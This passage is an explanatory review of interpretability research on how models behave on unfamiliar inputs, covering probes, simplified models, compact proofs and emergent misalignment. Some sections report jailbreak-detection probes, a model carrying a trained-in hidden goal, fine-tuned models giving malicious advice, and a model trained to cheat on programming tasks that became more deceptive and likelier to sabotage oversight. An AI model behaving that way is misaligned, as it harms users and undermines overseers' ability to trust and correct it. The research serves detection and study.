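The second test came from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and used different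 jailbreaks and harmless requests.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. A probe with a single sparse feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on new in-distribution examples but clearly worse on OOD ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes trained on every direction in the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ were also significantly worse on OOD examples than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore discarded relevant information, so limiting the number of features wasn't the only problem.

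The sparse features did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, though they thought they could have found this by simpler means. They removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes, since those might otherwise have relied on the formatting. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

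The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share two authors. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, also argued that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false even if an autoencoder decomposed the activations perfectly. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. The pruning experiment came close to this, but a language model chose the features, and the results were mixed.

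One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counts against the autoencoders, because their probes should at least have come close if the autoencoders had found the right concepts. The researcher added that the change of priorities was also based on failures at other tasks and known flaws in the features. The original objection seems right about the number of features, but it doesn't explain why the probes that used the whole reconstruction also did worse.

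Marks's preferred use of sparse features is to remove an unwanted influence when no suitable labelled data exist. In an earlier experiment with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, Marks and colleagues identified and removed features related to gender, without needing examples in which gender and profession varied separately. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than expected, but still thinks removing features could work where no such shortcut exists.

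### Simplified models that extrapolate differently

People usually interpret a simplified version of a model because the whole model is too complicated to read. They might keep only the directions in which its activations vary most, or sort the activations into a few clusters. The simplified version may match the model on familiar inputs but not on others.

Suppose a network's answer depends on whether a + b is positive, where a and b are independent internal variables, normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A simplified network that drops b keeps 99 per cent of the variance and gives the same answer as the original 97 per cent of the time. On new inputs where a also has a standard deviation of 1, the same two networks agree only 75 per cent of the time, because b now affects the answer as much as a does.

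In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found gaps of this kind in real networks. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to predict which type of closing bracket came next when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

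The trained networks appeared to count the nesting depth in the first layer. The second layer used this count to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention by reducing the vectors that determine it to a few dimensions, replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster, or putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

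With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering caused a similar gap. The strongest directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the network needed on harder strings.

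The version that put all the attention on one position matched the original on one OOD test, which used unfamiliar patterns. On another, which used strings nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. Someone who studied this version would therefore overestimate how well the network generalises, whereas the four-dimensional version would lead them to underestimate it.

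Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified the networks by reducing the attention vectors in one attention head at a time, where a head is a unit that computes one attention pattern. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java. The most sensitive head appeared to copy repeated text. With that head simplified, agreement on words that had appeared earlier in the function was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in another language.

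The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because many nearby clues help predict them. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifications are riskiest where a network must use one feature precisely, as an algorithm does. This is awkward for mechanistic interpretability researchers, who are most interested in those cases.

Including out-of-distribution inputs in the data used for simplification might reduce the gap, but someone would have to know which inputs to include. Even then, a feature that matters for generalisation may account for little of the variance.

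These experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time. The DeepMind result suggests that a similar problem occurs in much larger models, since replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction removed information that probes needed on out-of-distribution prompts. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of mechanistic interpretability.

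### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation is safer to rely on if it comes with a proof that covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

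The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 40, 35, 35 and 35, the 40 gets more than 99 per cent of the attention, but if the other three numbers are 39, it gets only about 53 per cent. Copying works reliably for numbers from about 7 upwards, so it can fail only if all four numbers are below about 7, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

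Each proof has two parts. The first calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this bound holds for any network of this type.

The most direct way to calculate the network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives an exact answer, but it needs no understanding of the network and quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

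A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if no number besides the largest and the last could cause a wrong answer by itself, a mixture of the other numbers can't either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, because the network mostly ignores order.

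Proofs that use the whole explanation are shorter still. Attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to, so these proofs can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whatever values would harm performance most, whereas an ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages.

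| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Same, but bound the parts separately | 2 million | 34.9 |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds 5y to the score of the right answer and another part subtracts 5y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0. But if we take the worst case for each part separately, the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 5, giving a total of -5, which would require y to be 0 and 1 at the same time. The better proof avoids much of this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

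The tightness of a short proof's guarantee depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. One group of proofs treats attention as depending on a single pattern, the size of the number attended to. Across the 151 networks, the guarantee tended to be higher when this pattern was more dominant, even though the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for evaluating mechanistic explanations, because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

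The proofs cover every input the network can accept, whether or not it occurred in training. However, they guarantee only average accuracy, with all inputs counted equally. An accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent allows errors on up to 4.7 per cent of inputs, and those inputs could make up most of another distribution. Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions, but this requires specifying the distribution and defining a correct answer, which is simple when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but very hard for a conversation.

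### Why unexplained parts add up

The parts of a model that an explanation leaves out tend to look like noise. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the product of four matrices determines most of the attention. A single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, accounts for nearly all of that product. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to guarantee any useful level of accuracy.

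The problem can get much worse with depth. Suppose a network has 30 layers and works in 1,000 dimensions, and each layer doubles the part of an error that lies along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A random error has only about 3 per cent of its length along any given direction. If the directions in different layers are unrelated, the error typically grows by about 5 per cent over the 30 layers. A proof based only on the fact that each layer can double an error has to allow for growth by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion.

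To do better, the proof would need a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. In the example, such an estimate would give the 5 per cent. But it assumes that errors have no special relation to the directions the layers amplify. An adversary would look for inputs that break this assumption, and ordinary unfamiliar inputs might break it too.

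### Attempts at larger cases

Researchers have since written compact proofs for transformers that learned modular addition and more general group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

Other work proves narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated set, and to look for a counterexample if it doesn't. The same approach can test whether each connection in the circuit is necessary under a particular kind of ablation. The paper also proposes designing or modifying transformers to make claims about their circuits easier to check. It doesn't aim to verify a whole language model,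 and its guarantees apply only to inputs in the stated set.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists for all inputs within a certain distance of that input. This addresses the worry that a circuit might be peculiar to the input on which it was found. The method scales to a layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but its bounds loosen as the number of dimensions grows, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points for that layer. A guarantee for a small neighbourhood is also of little use for an input that differs in many ways at once, as most OOD inputs do.

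### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific account of how networks work, and a pragmatic camp, which wants interventions that solve particular problems.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved away from the ambitious view. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that interpreting a network would not let us be confident that it isn't deceptive, and that we shouldn't expect any field of safety research to provide that confidence. The reason, according to the interview's summary, is that models are too complex and messy for robust guarantees. Wiblin added that even if we understood 90 per cent of a model, the deception could be in the other 10 per cent. Nanda still thought that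 a moderately reliable way of finding deception would be very useful alongside other safeguards.

Nanda also described an explanation that failed on a different kind of input. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the stored fact. But when a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a signal so strong that it overrode other facts, which questions about the tower alone couldn't reveal.

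In one competition to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, teams with sparse autoencoders succeeded. Marks, who helped run the competition, later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. This makes the result weaker evidence that the task required looking inside the model.

Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more valuable than rough ones, and expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough explanations should already be useful. That seems reasonable for finding a suspicious feature and then testing it. It is less convincing for guarantees, where the small unexplained parts can determine the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

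Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about the long term. They expect a mathematical theory of training to make progress within a decade on questions such as what a feature is, a term with no agreed formal definition. They compare the theory they want to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would mostly predict averages, though, and they explicitly prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

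## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

An explanation that leaves out part of a model might still be enough to predict what the model does on new inputs. The most direct test is to study the model's internals using only in-distribution data, predict its outputs on out-of-distribution inputs, and then run the model on those inputs to check the predictions. Li and colleagues note that interpretability researchers rarely do this, and usually test an explanation by predicting the effect of an ablation.

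### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The main task in Li and colleagues' experiments is to accept or reject strings of round brackets. A network could learn to accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or it could learn the stricter rule that the brackets must also nest properly, which means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. Only the first accepts `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but whose third bracket closes nothing.

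The training data fit both rules equally well, because half of the strings satisfy both and the other half satisfy neither. The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings with equal counts and faulty nesting, which lie outside the support of the training distribution. A network that counts accepts all of them, and one that checks nesting rejects all of them. (A network that drifted towards the best constant answer, as many image classifiers do, would give each string about a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable.)

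The 270 transformers differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay and random seeds. All of them got at least 99 per cent of new in-distribution strings right. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 networks accepted every string, three rejected every string, and the rest fell in between. Changing only a random seed could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. In-distribution accuracy therefore did not indicate which rule a network had learned.

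### Forecasting the rule from attention

Each network classifies a string at a marker that follows it, so the researchers looked at how each head distributes attention from this marker over the brackets. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions, whether violations get more attention or less, on at least 80 per cent of the in-distribution strings that contain both.

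A network with a hierarchical head is predicted to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting by spreading its attention almost evenly. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned to check nesting.

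Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out networks. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used for the forecast | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
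| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks trained with the same settings had already been seen, the settings predicted a network's behaviour on unseen inputs better than its internals did. The internals became useful when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, because the settings then predicted almost nothing.

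The five statistics are simple quantities, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, and have no particular connection to nesting. They still predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. So the internals contain a signal that a person can use without understanding it.

### A head that works against its own rule

Hierarchical heads come in two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise attends more to non-violations. Every OOD string ends with equal counts, so its last position is never a violation.

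To test whether these heads help implement the nesting rule, the researchers replaced all of a network's attention patterns with uniform attention. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer OOD strings after the change, which suggests that those heads had been helping. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their attention had been suppressing the rule that it predicted. Ablating one head at a time had the same effects, but smaller.

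This reversal appears when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the OOD strings. The forecast relies on heads sorted by their in-distribution behaviour, and ablating those heads tended to reduce nesting whatever their type. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution consistently favoured violations on the OOD strings. The evidence that the forecasting heads themselves suppress the rule is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

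The ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on in-distribution and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ran the usual ablation test on familiar strings would conclude that these attention patterns hardly matter. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks were similarly misleading because they matched the originals on familiar patterns but not on others.

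### Which verb to move

A second experiment used 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two are the same word in every training sentence.

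The two rules form different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The 79 networks had the same settings apart from their random seeds, so the settings couldn't predict differences in the networks' behaviour.

The internal sign was an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, places more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of in-distribution sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76 per cent of those 59 favoured the main auxiliary on out-of-distribution sentences. Of all the networks that favoured the main auxiliary on those sentences, 85 per cent had such a head.

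The forecast from the heads is right about 72 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than making the same prediction for every network. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the main auxiliary, so always predicting that would be right 67 per cent of the time. Ablating the heads changed OOD behaviour by less than one percentage point on average and left in-distribution accuracy perfect, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule here. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general finding.

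### A shortcut that showed only outside the distribution

Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither expected rule on the OOD strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay.

This shortcut alone would get only about 75 per cent of in-distribution strings right. Every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket, but so do about half of the faulty ones. The networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on these strings, so they must also have been using something else.

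Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is vestigial, meaning that a network relied on it early in training and later learned to suppress it only on in-distribution strings. Weight decay tends to remove parts that no longer help, and every one-layer network with weight decay ended up counting. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase. But the researchers didn't isolate a circuit for the shortcut, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

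The same outputs have a simpler description that doesn't involve suppression. Suppose a network applies one rule to every string, accepting it if the counts match and the first bracket is an opening one. In the training distribution, every string with matching counts is properly nested and so begins with an opening bracket, which means the second condition never changes an answer. On the OOD strings the counts always match, so the second condition decides every answer.

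On either account, testing the network's outputs on in-distribution strings, however many, would not reveal the part that controls its behaviour on OOD strings. An ablation tested on in-distribution strings could easily miss it too. The attention forecast correctly predicts that these 18 networks won't check nesting, but one would then naturally guess that they count. Forecasting this way means choosing among rules that someone has already thought of, and nobody had thought of the shortcut these networks use until the researchers examined the OOD outputs.

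### Predicting single errors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to predict which of a single model's answers will be wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on tasks for which researchers have at least a partial account of the intermediate variables the model uses to reach its answers. They then search for the directions in the activations that carry each variable, using interchange ablation to check that the answer changes as the account predicts.

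For example, "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to" should continue with "Ann". According to the account of this task, the model computes whether the answer is the first or second name, then copies the name in that position. The researchers use this position variable to predict errors in two ways.

Counterfactual simulation takes the activations that carry the position ("first") and inserts them into sentences that the model already handles correctly, such as one about Carol and Dave where the right answer is Dave. If the model now answers "Carol", the first name, the insertion has had the expected effect. The more often this happens across different sentences, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct.

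Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction. Huang and colleagues hoped this confidence would be low for activations unlike those in the classifier's training data. That is doubtful, because linear classifiers, like ReLU networks, usually become more confident far from their training data.

They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with an ordinary probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. Each score is the probability that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, first in-distribution and then after a change to the prompts that shouldn't affect the task. Where two versions of counterfactual simulation differ, the table gives the higher score.

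| Task and OOD change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (different currency) | 0.793 / 0.631 | 0.955 / 0.627 | 0.888 / 0.777 | 0.907 / 0.856 |
| Who received the object? (names from another language) | 0.935 / 0.767 | 0.822 / 0.607 | 0.804 / 0.611 | 0.999 / 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (different worked examples) | 0.796 / 0.693 | 0.895 / 0.858 | 0.603 / 0.652 | 0.924 / 0.931 |
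| Multiple-choice exams (distracting text) | 0.810 / 0.770 | 0.804 / 0.694 | 0.798 / 0.774 | 0.785 / 0.810 |
| Following an instruction about Harry Potter (rephrased) | 0.682 / 0.739 | 0.940 / 0.648 | 0.774 / 0.649 | 0.919 / 0.772 |

The ordinary probe did best in-distribution on the price and Harry Potter tasks, then lost most of its advantage over guessing when the prompts changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests, while value probing was much less consistent.

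These comparisons vary both the method and the part of the model it uses, so training the same kind of probe in different places is a cleaner test of whether causal features matter. Averaged over the ten OOD tests, a probe on the causal variables scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for one at the end of the prompt and 0.68 for one on background activations, which are irrelevant to the task according to the account. This supports the researchers' view that causal features matter, although the background probe scored higher than the causal one when they rephrased the sentences about names (0.749 against 0.665).

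The score of 0.997 should be interpreted with some caution. To judge whether an insertion worked, the researchers need to know which position the inserted activations should carry, and for this task they infer it from either the test sentence or the model's own answer. Inferring it from the sentence amounts to already knowing the right answer. If they infer it from the model's answer, a model that clearly computed the wrong position would pass the check.

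The method also requires running the model on each new input, and then several more times on the altered sentences. It could flag doubtful answers while a model is in use, but it can't identify beforehand which kinds of input will cause trouble, which is what Li and colleagues try to forecast. It also predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be.

### Prediction without causation

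A predictive explanation succeeds if it forecasts a model's outputs correctly, and a causal explanation succeeds if it correctly describes the effects of intervening on the model's parts. Huang and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because only features that the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour when the inputs change. Li and colleagues reply that a part can indicate which rule the model follows without carrying out that rule. They compare this to genetics, where studies can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without showing that one causes the other.

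The results are compatible because one study compares networks and the other compares inputs to a single network. If a head tends to develop in networks that learn the nesting rule, its presence can identify those networks even if the head does nothing useful. But this works only while new networks resemble the ones used to find the connection, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings suggests that the connection weakens. The connection would also be hard to establish for a large language model, since nobody trains hundreds of copies to see which internal features accompany which behaviour.

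A causal account can be tested on one model, and it gives a reason to expect the prediction to hold on new inputs. That reason isn't conclusive, since some heads changed their behaviour on OOD strings. A representation's causal role also doesn't guarantee that it predicts errors well. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations strongly affected the answer but predicted OOD errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

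### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In both studies, the researchers knew the alternatives and designed the tests around them. In large language models, the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has thought to test for. A well-known example comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised dataset.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. These questions are out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but not relative to the pretraining data.

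Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Fine-tuning on correct advice didn't cause it.

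To look for an explanation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that affected the misbehaviour most.

The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

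The proposed explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Making a malicious or sarcastic character more active makes bad advice more likely, which reduces the loss on the fine-tuning data. But that character also influences answers about money and power, so the change affects answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona explanation well, although related text would probably be found for any feature that responds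 to villains.

### What anyone predicted in advance

Wang and colleagues developed most of this explanation after the broad misbehaviour had been observed. They call the misbehaviour surprising, and they began with models already known to show it and questions already known to reveal it. They report that the toxic persona feature perfectly separates the misaligned models they examined from the others. But they had used nine of those misaligned models to rank the features, so the separation isn't an independent test.

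Some of their results come closer to prediction. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, but the misbehaviour score was 0 per cent. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The rise in activity was therefore an early warning that data with a larger share of bad examples would cause misbehaviour. It doesn't show that the model trained with 5 per cent bad examples would ever misbehave.

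A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0 per cent on the main test, but the feature was more active in it. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is probably the study's best evidence that the feature can reveal more than the behaviour used to find it.

Wang and colleagues also ranked features by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and someone reading through those 100 might well have become suspicious. But the next step, finding which features cause misbehaviour, used questions chosen to reveal it, and the researchers say they don't know how well that step would work without such questions.

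Internals can also help predict which questions a model will answer badly after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on evaluation questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answer to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. The inputs were squared dot products with 150 randomly chosen activation vectors, so the method gives almost no explanation of why harmlessness varies between questions.

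The forecast is also incomplete, because the researchers needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions to fit the predictor. Someone would therefore have to fine-tune the model and grade some of its answers first. Zhang and colleagues add that the original model can't fully explain which questions it will misbehave on after fine-tuning, because those questions differ between fine-tuning datasets. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some, which the persona explanation doesn't obviously predict.

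### A public competition

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test such forecasts on strong mathematical models. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition for systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Each entry to the challenge receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

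The organisers write a short program for each problem that computes the correct answer from its inputs. This lets them change the side lengths in a triangle problem, for example, and get the new answer without solving it by hand. They plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 240 test cases. They leave out cases where a model's success or failure isn't clear-cut, so the results may overstate how well a method would do on ordinary problems.

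Two simple methods give an idea of how difficult this prediction is. On a sample of the data with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time (±10 points). These margins are too wide to conclude much from the difference, although confidence signals also beat the ordinary probe in most of Huang and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests.

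Entries may use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistics of the model's behaviour. The proposed rules don't appear to stop a team from writing its own variations of a problem and running the model on them. A winning entry might therefore predict failures well without explaining anything about how the model works. It would still be a useful baseline for interpretability methods to beat.

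The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists 25 October 2026 as the entry deadline and 11 December as the workshop date. No results had appeared by early October.
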